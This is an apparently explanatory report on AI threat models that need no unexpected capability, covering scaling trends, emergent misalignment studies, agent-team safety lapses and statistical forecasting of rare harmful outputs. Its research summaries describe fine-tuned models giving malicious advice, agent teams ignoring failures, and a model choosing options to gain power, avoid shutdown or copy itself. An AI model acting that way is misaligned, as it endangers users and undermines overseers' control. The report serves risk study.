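# Catastrophic AI threat models that need no new or unexpected capability

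## What a threat model is, and why surprise matters to some of them

In the study of AI risk, a threat model sets out the steps by which AI could lead to a given harm and the conditions each step needs. Researchers borrowed the term from computer security, where an engineer protecting a system writes down who might attack it, what the attacker wants and how they would get in. A terrorist group using a chatbot to help make a pathogen fits this older sense well, but the AI usage is looser and also covers harms with no attacker, such as those caused by a fault in the software that balances a power grid.

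Companies that build AI use threat models to decide which dangers to test for. Meta's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades, describes scenarios by the tasks a malicious user would give a model and sets risk thresholds by how far the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. The graders wanted the individual steps of each pathway laid out in the event trees or fault trees that safety engineers use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly criticizes the whole field for having few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to pose a catastrophic threat.

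The steps let a critic who finds the conclusion absurd say which step they reject. *Threat Model Literature Review*, an online survey of such arguments, describes a well-known example. In it, AI systems outperform the best humans at some important tasks, such as scientific research or persuasion, and make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. These systems take actions that increase their power, which eventually disempowers humans. People try to prevent this and probably fail, because the technical problem is hard and they cannot coordinate.

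A little probability makes this more exact. If the steps are s₁ to sₙ, the chance that the harm arrives by this route is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given all the earlier steps).

A chain of individually likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all four happen is about 24%. The harm itself may be more likely than that, because it could happen in other ways. New evidence changes the probability of the whole chain only if it changes the probability of at least one step.

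### How a threat model differs from a forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen and when. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the same tasks take a human expert. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. That makes a forecast like Cotra's harder to check, though anyone can still try once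 its date arrives.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares a threat model to the work NASA does before a space mission, when engineers list the failures plausible enough to deserve attention without arguing that any of them will occur. A safe landing does not show that the list was wrong, and a threat model is likewise not refuted when the catastrophe it describes fails to happen. A critic who wants to refute a threat model has to show that a step cannot happen or that its conditions do not hold.

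The conditions in a threat model are often forecasts themselves. Bales deals with this by taking certain claims about the future as given and asking what could follow. Bales assumes that AI becomes steadily more capable and more widespread, but that no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Bales then argues that harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could make one another worse, to the point of catastrophe. A reader who expects a much stranger future can still accept the reasoning from those premises.

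### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, the lasting loss of essential services, or the permanent loss of human control over society. It is existential if humanity cannot recover. Bales uses only this narrower sense, taking the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest example, and Ord also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would meet the wider definition of a catastrophe but probably not the existential one.

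Either reading sets a high bar for catastrophe. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. This was a serious harm but fell far short of a catastrophe. A threat model that ends with more attacks like WannaCry is therefore incomplete. It needs a further step in which the attacks become so frequent or severe, or combine with so much else, that hospitals stay shut.

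### Two stories

Nearly every threat model has a step that requires an AI model to have some capability. A capability is what a model can do when it is set up well and tries, while propensity is how likely it is to behave in a certain way when it has the chance. Setting a model up well takes work, and a careless tester can easily conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sets up its tests. The testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results of its actions. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that come from the set-up. They then run the real test, with six attempts at each task, and check the successes for cheating.

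Suppose a developer tests a model and finds, correctly, that it cannot break into a well-defended computer network. The developer trains a larger successor in the same way, expects it to be only somewhat more capable, and keeps the same safeguards. The successor can break into such networks. Nobody looked for this ability because nobody foresaw it, and the model gets past every safeguard that was designed for a model without it.

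In the other story, the developer's tests are thorough and accurate. Companies and governments then give the model a million jobs. It approves payments, answers patients' questions and orders parts for power stations, and it does only what its testers had already seen it do. If a catastrophe follows, the causes are the number of jobs, what they put the model in charge of, and how its ordinary mistakes are distributed across those jobs.

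The first story requires surprise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. That policy works if measurement keeps ahead of ability, but it fails if an ability appears unexpectedly between two tests. In the second story, the harm would occur even if the measurements were perfect.

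LessWrong's entry on *threat models* credits the safety researcher Rohin Shah with the idea that a threat model should ideally combine two parts, a development model of how people come to build artificial general intelligence and a risk model of how that leads to existential catastrophe. The unforeseen ability in the first story belongs to the development model. In the second story, development is fairly unremarkable, and almost everything that matters happens after release.

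### Trends, and what they predict

Calling an ability unforeseen implies that others could have been foreseen. Researchers usually forecast abilities from a scaling trend, which is a regular relation between the performance of AI models and the resources used to make them, or their release dates. They fit the trend to past models and extend it to future ones. The best-known examples, called scaling laws, describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls with the amount of computation C used in training roughly as a × C⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by the same factor.

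Cotra's forecast was based on a trend in another quantity, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model takes or can run unattended.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure by timing skilled professionals on software tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours, and then running AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted the curve

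p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The fitted value h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, one of about 110 minutes. In between, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

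A horizon of 110 minutes is less impressive than it may sound. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. Because the curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of time, a model should also manage about one in five tasks four to six times longer than its horizon. Doublings also don't all represent the same gain. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the data and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way.

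Trends can also change pace. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days, which means roughly sixfold growth in a year, while a seven-month doubling time would give a little over threefold. Cotra's forecast went wrong in this way, as models did the expected kind of thing sooner than expected. That surprise was about timing, whereas the surprise in the first story is about which abilities exist at all. The early arrival of an expected ability is weak evidence for that second kind of surprise.

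### Where the worry about surprise came from

The standard account of that stronger kind of surprise comes from two 2022 papers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote the earlier one, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They observed that the overall performance of large language models improves so regularly with scale that developers can plan investments around it, while particular skills can arrive abruptly. In their clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. A single task is such a small part of what a model does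 that performance on it can change fast without disturbing the average. They also noted that a model can surprise people without getting bigger. Because people can put any request to a language model, a finished one may have an ability that nobody notices until someone happens to ask for it. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

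A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name and definition that most later work has used. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random for a long stretch and then rises sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. The most instructive may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with several times more computation, and it beat chance, which showed that more scale was enough.

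Three-digit addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, absent from every smaller model that a cautious developer could study first. Wei and colleagues suggested that such "emergent risks" might include inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. If they are right, clean test results for one model are weak evidence that the next larger model is safe, which makes the first of the two stories much more plausible.

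Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps are real or an effect of how the tests are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the central dispute in the field. The answer would not settle how serious catastrophic AI risk is in general, because the developer in the second story could have had smooth curves all along. If sudden emergence turned out to be rare, or an illusion of measurement, which threat models would lose support?

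## What it means to need no new capability

An expected-capability threat model involves only abilities that AI systems have already shown in tests or that can be expected from a measured trend. A threat model would lose support only if one of its steps depended on an ability that nobody foresaw, and this kind has no such step.

The strict version of the definition requires that tests have already shown, in existing models, every ability that the steps need. The looser version also accepts abilities that no test has shown yet but that models will have by a stated date if existing trends continue. Without that date, almost any ability would qualify, because someone could claim that AI will have it one day.

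Suppose one step needs an AI with a time horizon of 100 hours on software tasks, and the best model so far has a horizon of 25 hours. The threat model doesn't meet the strict version of the definition, because the horizon would have to double twice more. That would take about nine and a half months at the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the models of 2024, or 14 months at their longer-run rate. The threat model therefore meets the looser version for dates after the trend reaches 100 hours, and it will also meet the strict version once a model tests at that level.

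This difference affects how we should update on evidence about emergence. The probability of a looser threat model is the chance that the trend holds until T multiplied by the chances of the other steps in the chain. A strict threat model has no such factor for the trend, so its probability would not change if researchers proved that abilities never jump. The same proof would probably make the looser threat model more likely, since smooth trends are safer to extend. If the trend stalled, only the looser threat model would become less likely.

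A threat model can meet either version of "no new capability" too easily if it describes an ability broadly. "Can write code" covers writing every existing piece of malware, so the description has to stay close to what someone has tested. It also has to account for reliability, because completing a task half the time doesn't show that a model can do the same task unattended for a year.

### Four things that can be surprising

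A threat model can meet the strict definition and still describe events that would surprise everyone, because the definition rules out only surprises about a model's capability. The surprise could instead come from the model's propensity, the way many models behave together, or how society responds.

*PropensityBench*, a set of tests for harmful propensities in language models, criticizes safety evaluation for concentrating on capability. Regulators have started to ask AI developers to consider more than capability. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also covers propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and affordances, such as how much human oversight a model has.

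### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied surprise about propensity dates from February 2025. Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues had been studying how well language models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no hint of it.

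The new model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tested it on other subjects. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but when a researcher posing as a wife said she'd had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It answered a philosophy question by writing that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

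Some people said afterwards that this was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a reply from Owain Evans, Truthful AI's founder, who said that before publishing, the team had surveyed researchers who did not know the results and had not expected them.

Emergent misalignment requires no new ability, despite its name. GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines before the training that misaligned it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave more direct evidence. They broke down the model's internal activity into features and found one that corresponded to a toxic persona. When they artificially strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers without any training on bad data. They suggest that such training may tap into "a representation already present in the model".

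Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for changes in ability as well. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested each on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions. Averaged over the datasets, six of the eight stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their earlier scores. To measure misbehaviour they used

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

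where r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning, so that Δ is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the model used up. Averaged over eight kinds of misbehaviour, Δ ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.67 points of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen may have escaped because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

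Emergent misalignment, a propensity that surprised researchers in 2025, may also have been partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close various prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the models' internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reporting the best layer of each model made the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. Li and colleagues also dispute that the models acquire a general evil persona, since models they simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

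It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely with 200 harmless training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but one that depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could go bad and recover repeatedly.

Emergent misalignment needs no new capability, whichever side of this disagreement is right. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for a narrow job, makes it malicious without noticing, and installs it in a hospital. This scenario requires a change in propensity, which tests of the original model would probably miss, but no new ability.

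### Groups of models, and the people around them

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, so only the number of agents and their roles differed. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

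The teams' programs also cost less to run, so the gap partly reflects a different trade-off, though nobody had told the teams to give more weight to saving money. Their agents checked the finished program for safety less often and were more likely to ignore or explain away failures they noticed outside their own task. The same model had the smallest gap of the five on another task, so testing a single agent, or even a team on one task, reveals little about how safely a team will act on another.

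Agents don't need to be on a team for this to happen. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 GPT agents choose routes after receiving a routing tip. A one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made them crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a related problem among personal assistants. A single agent working for everybody fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as a group in which each user had their own agent.

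Society's response can be harder still to foresee. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate the effect, but on one prominent interpretation this helped start and spread the First World War. The trains worked "just as intended", and an engineer who knew everything a locomotive could do would have had no reason to expect them to contribute to a war.

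### Holding the model fixed

Srinivasan and colleagues' method also works as a thought experiment. An analyst holds every model at its measured ability, changes only the number of copies, their access, their roles and their users, and goes through the steps of the threat model again. If all the steps can still happen under an arrangement that people might plausibly set up, the threat model meets the strict definition. For the looser definition, the analyst holds the models at the ability that a trend predicts for date T.

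The factors that the test allows to vary already appear in law. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, states that systemic risk increases with "model capabilities and model reach", and lists autonomy, access to tools and methods of distribution among the other influences on that risk. The safety lab Apollo Research likewise separates a system's internal traits from its setting. Propensity is an internal trait, but the test lets it vary because the test concerns whether the chain needs a new ability.

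A threat model that adds copies of an AI can assume a new ability without saying so. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. If a step needs 100 copies to find a flaw that one copy can't find, someone must have tested 100 copies, or at least have a trend that predicts the result. A harmful side effect of running 100 copies doesn't need this evidence, because no step requires the copies to be good at producing it.

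If a billion people use a product that makes a disastrous error once in a billion uses, the expected number of such errors is one each time everybody uses it once. A million laboratory trials would almost certainly have missed the error, but the model has not changed since then, so this case passes the strict version. The model's failure rate remains unmeasured. A rare output would not pass if it required real skill, such as a working design that the model can't otherwise produce even with experts' help.

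It is less clear whether a workforce of AIs as able as human professionals would need a new capability. Such a workforce matters because it could replace people who can now limit others' power by refusing to cooperate. Under the strict version, it qualifies only for jobs in which tests show that models match professionals at the reliability the job demands. The looser version requires a trend that reaches that level by a stated date. Kwa and colleagues' trend comes from software tasks, so it is much stronger evidence about programmers' jobs than about those of tax inspectors or prison guards. Once a model can do a job, though, going from one AI worker to a million requires more computers but no new capability.

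A threat model needs a new capability if it relies on AI to design a weapon beyond any living expert's ability, when no test has shown that AI can do this and no dated trend predicts that it will. More users and better laboratories don't help if no copy of the AI can produce the design. A threat model can still rely on superhuman abilities that AI already has, such as chess, where programs have beaten every living player for years. A threat model in which AI helps a novice build a weapon that experts already know how to build might well qualify too.

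A threat model needs no new capability if it relies on a known skill used in an unforeseen way, provided that the skill is the same one somebody tested. Bales notes that AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts, and that the results could be used for blackmail. A developer who built such a system to help doctors might never have thought of blackmail, but a blackmailer would be using the same skill. The *AI Dungeon* players who got GPT-3 to discuss any topic are harder to classify, because some of the abilities they found may never have been tested.

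The 2010 "flash crash" is a partial precedent for a market crash caused by well-tested models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes how hard-to-predict interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a brief loss of roughly a trillion dollars in stock market value, which none of the systems was designed to cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics. The algorithms were relatively simple programs, so the crash clearly needed no new capability. However, the market recovered, so the crash, like WannaCry, fell far short of a catastrophe.

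### Misuse, accident and structure

People usually sort AI risks by cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse, in which people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. They add structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act. All three categories include some risks that need a new capability and some that don't.

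| | Needs no new ability | Needs an ability nobody has measured or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A blackmailer uses a system that already infers illness from social media posts | A terrorist group gets a weapon design beyond any living expert |
| Accident | A product with a billion users makes a one-in-a-billion error | A model under test breaks into networks that its developers had good reason to think it could not enter |
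| Structural | Trading programs, each well tested, crash a market together | AI learns to find hidden missile submarines, and nuclear powers come under pressure to strike first |

The submarine case is adapted from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who say that its plausibility remains to be seen. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. The danger is structural, but it depends on AI that can track submarines that were previously safe from tracking. If tests showed that ability, or a trend predicted it, the case would move to the other column and still be structural.

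Newer categories don't line up with the boundary either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Its misalignment category includes specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Existing systems already do this. The same category includes AI that improves itself in rapid jumps, which would need a new capability.

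The categories also overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

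## Rare failures multiplied by the scale of use

How soon a product makes its one-in-a-billion error depends on how many requests people send it. Let p be the chance that one request leads to the error and n the number of requests. Each request goes well with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

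When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of errors. In the table, p is one in a billion.

| Requests | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 95.0% |
| 7 billion | 7 | 99.9% |

If people send a billion requests a day, at least one error on any given day is more likely than not, and a week without one would be very unlikely.

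*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. It approximates the probability of a harmful output on a given day by multiplying these two numbers, which gives 1, or certainty. That product is actually the expected number of harmful outputs per day, and about 37% of days would have none.

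A billion requests a day is not much for a leading AI company. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, who would make about a billion requests a day if each made six a week. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users for late February. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October that its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

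Alphabet gave no figure for daily use, but it said its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for developers who build them into other software, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, or 4.6 billion requests if the average request takes 10,000 tokens. After a fourfold increase in use, an error that would have turned up once in four years turns up once a year, even if the model is no worse.

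Some requests are riskier than others (a request for a drug dose is riskier than one for a poem), but the formula's assumption that all carry the same risk matters little. If request i has risk pᵢ, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks as long as each is small.

Whether the errors are independent matters much more. Suppose the product still makes 365 errors a year, but they share a cause and all happen on one day. The average is still one a day, but the chance of an error on any particular day falls from 63% to about 0.3%.

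### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs n trials and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the borderline rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

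Developers usually test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A thousand clean trials rule out failure rates above 0.3%. At a billion requests a day, a rate just under that would mean nearly three million daily failures. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take three billion clean trials, and the product could still fail about once a day.

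This is the best case for the tester, because the rule holds only if the trials resemble the requests people will make and the tester recognises failures when they occur. A model that writes subtly insecure code could easily pass three billion trials if the tester only checks that the programs run.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. A tester who asks once will probably see only a refusal. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same number of queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour they are looking for.

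From these elicitation probabilities they define two measures of danger. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. If the queries are attempts to get dangerous information, it is roughly the success rate of the best attempt. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour if people ask each one once. This is the product formula for unequal risks given above, with the elicitation probabilities as the pᵢ.

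Both measures depend heavily on the few worst queries, which a small test set probably doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a relation that holds for many distributions:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are constants. To find them, the researchers give each query the score −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

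Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at n = 10,000 and 1.78 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore elicit the failure about 1.7% of the time, although a tester who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

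Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out information about making or handling it. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models they tested, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic made them from.

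The forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

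Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time. This method leans towards caution, but it still underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk across as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability. A developer who finds the most effective jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) and blocks them one by one could therefore leave most of that risk in place.

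In most of these experiments, the behaviour was writing one exact sentence, because researchers can calculate the probability of that without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so these numbers understate the danger. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

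These failures don't require an attacker. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, covering fields such as sales and medicine and a range of personalities. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in a real job. Still, the experiment closely resembles what happens when thousands of companies each adapt the same model and nobody tests every version.

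The gap between testing and real use is also much larger than any in these experiments, which forecast to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. If the line in the worked example continued that far beyond the data, the worst query would succeed about 45% of the time. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries. However, when they used it to decide which of two models should search for jailbreaks, it tended to overestimate the probabilities, and by more when forecasting to larger numbers of queries. They did not study what happens when the queries change, as they would if attackers adapted to the model.

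### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling because it takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sampled heavily, then found a way to get the same information with less compute. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set for testing whether models refuse, without using any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once in greedy mode, always picking the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

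| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share of answers that were harmful was far smaller than these figures, because a request that draws a harmful answer one time in 10,000 still has a 63% chance of counting in the right-hand column. Sampling only one answer per request missed most of the risk and hid differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe at first. When the researchers sampled more answers, the share of requests that drew a harmful one was ten percentage points higher for Llama.

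Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and when failures are this rare, its mistakes can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests that drew only harmless answers would still appear to have drawn a harmful one. For Olmo, the judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests, so its rate of false alarms on that model can't have been much above one in 50,000. Unless it was much worse at judging the other models, most of the failures by Llama and Qwen were real, though this is less clear for Phi-4.

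Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusing. They draw answers from this version, which misbehaves often, and correct for having done so. If P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x and U(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it, each harmful answer counts as P(x)/U(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the average over all k sampled answers:

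(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/U(x) over the harmful ones.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The original's rate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The unsafe version has to misbehave in the ways the original would, or the average will depend on a few answers with very large weights. The researchers therefore searched for a version that was unsafe enough but not too different from the original. They could then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from just 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

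They then used the estimates that need less compute to see how much the wording of a request matters. Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread". A tester with a perfect estimate for one wording therefore still knows little about the next. Testing many wordings works better, since estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests gave good predictions of the worst risks among the other 70%.

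The failure rates probably don't carry over to the leading models of late 2026, which are larger and have had different safety training. The method needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. The statistical point still applies, though. A model that passes a test that samples one answer per question may still fail on many of the same questions in use.

### How much harm a failure does

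Most failures do little harm. One StrongREJECT request asks for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. If a model writes a thousand such emails a day, some people will lose money, but society will keep functioning. The expected harm is n × p × h, where n is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use results in a failure, and h is the average harm from one failure. More use increases the total harm and the total benefit in the same proportion. If a society is content with a product when a million people use it, this calculation alone is no reason to object when a billion do.

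Scale alone produces many minor harms. For a catastrophe, either a single output must be able to do enormous damage, many failures must happen at once, or small harms must accumulate faster than people recover from them.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the risk when a single output is enough to cause a catastrophe, provided that n counts only the requests that could lead to one. A useful answer about weaponising a pathogen does no harm if the person asking is a curious student. If a thousand people in the world have the will and the means to use it, and each asks once, a one-in-a-billion failure rate gives a total risk of one in a million, however many other people use the model. Repeated attempts raise the risk. A person who can ask 10,000 times, with a one-in-10,000 chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting an answer. The relevant volume can also be very large when the AI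 acts for itself, since a system that can move money or change the settings of a power station can cause harm without a malicious person using its output.

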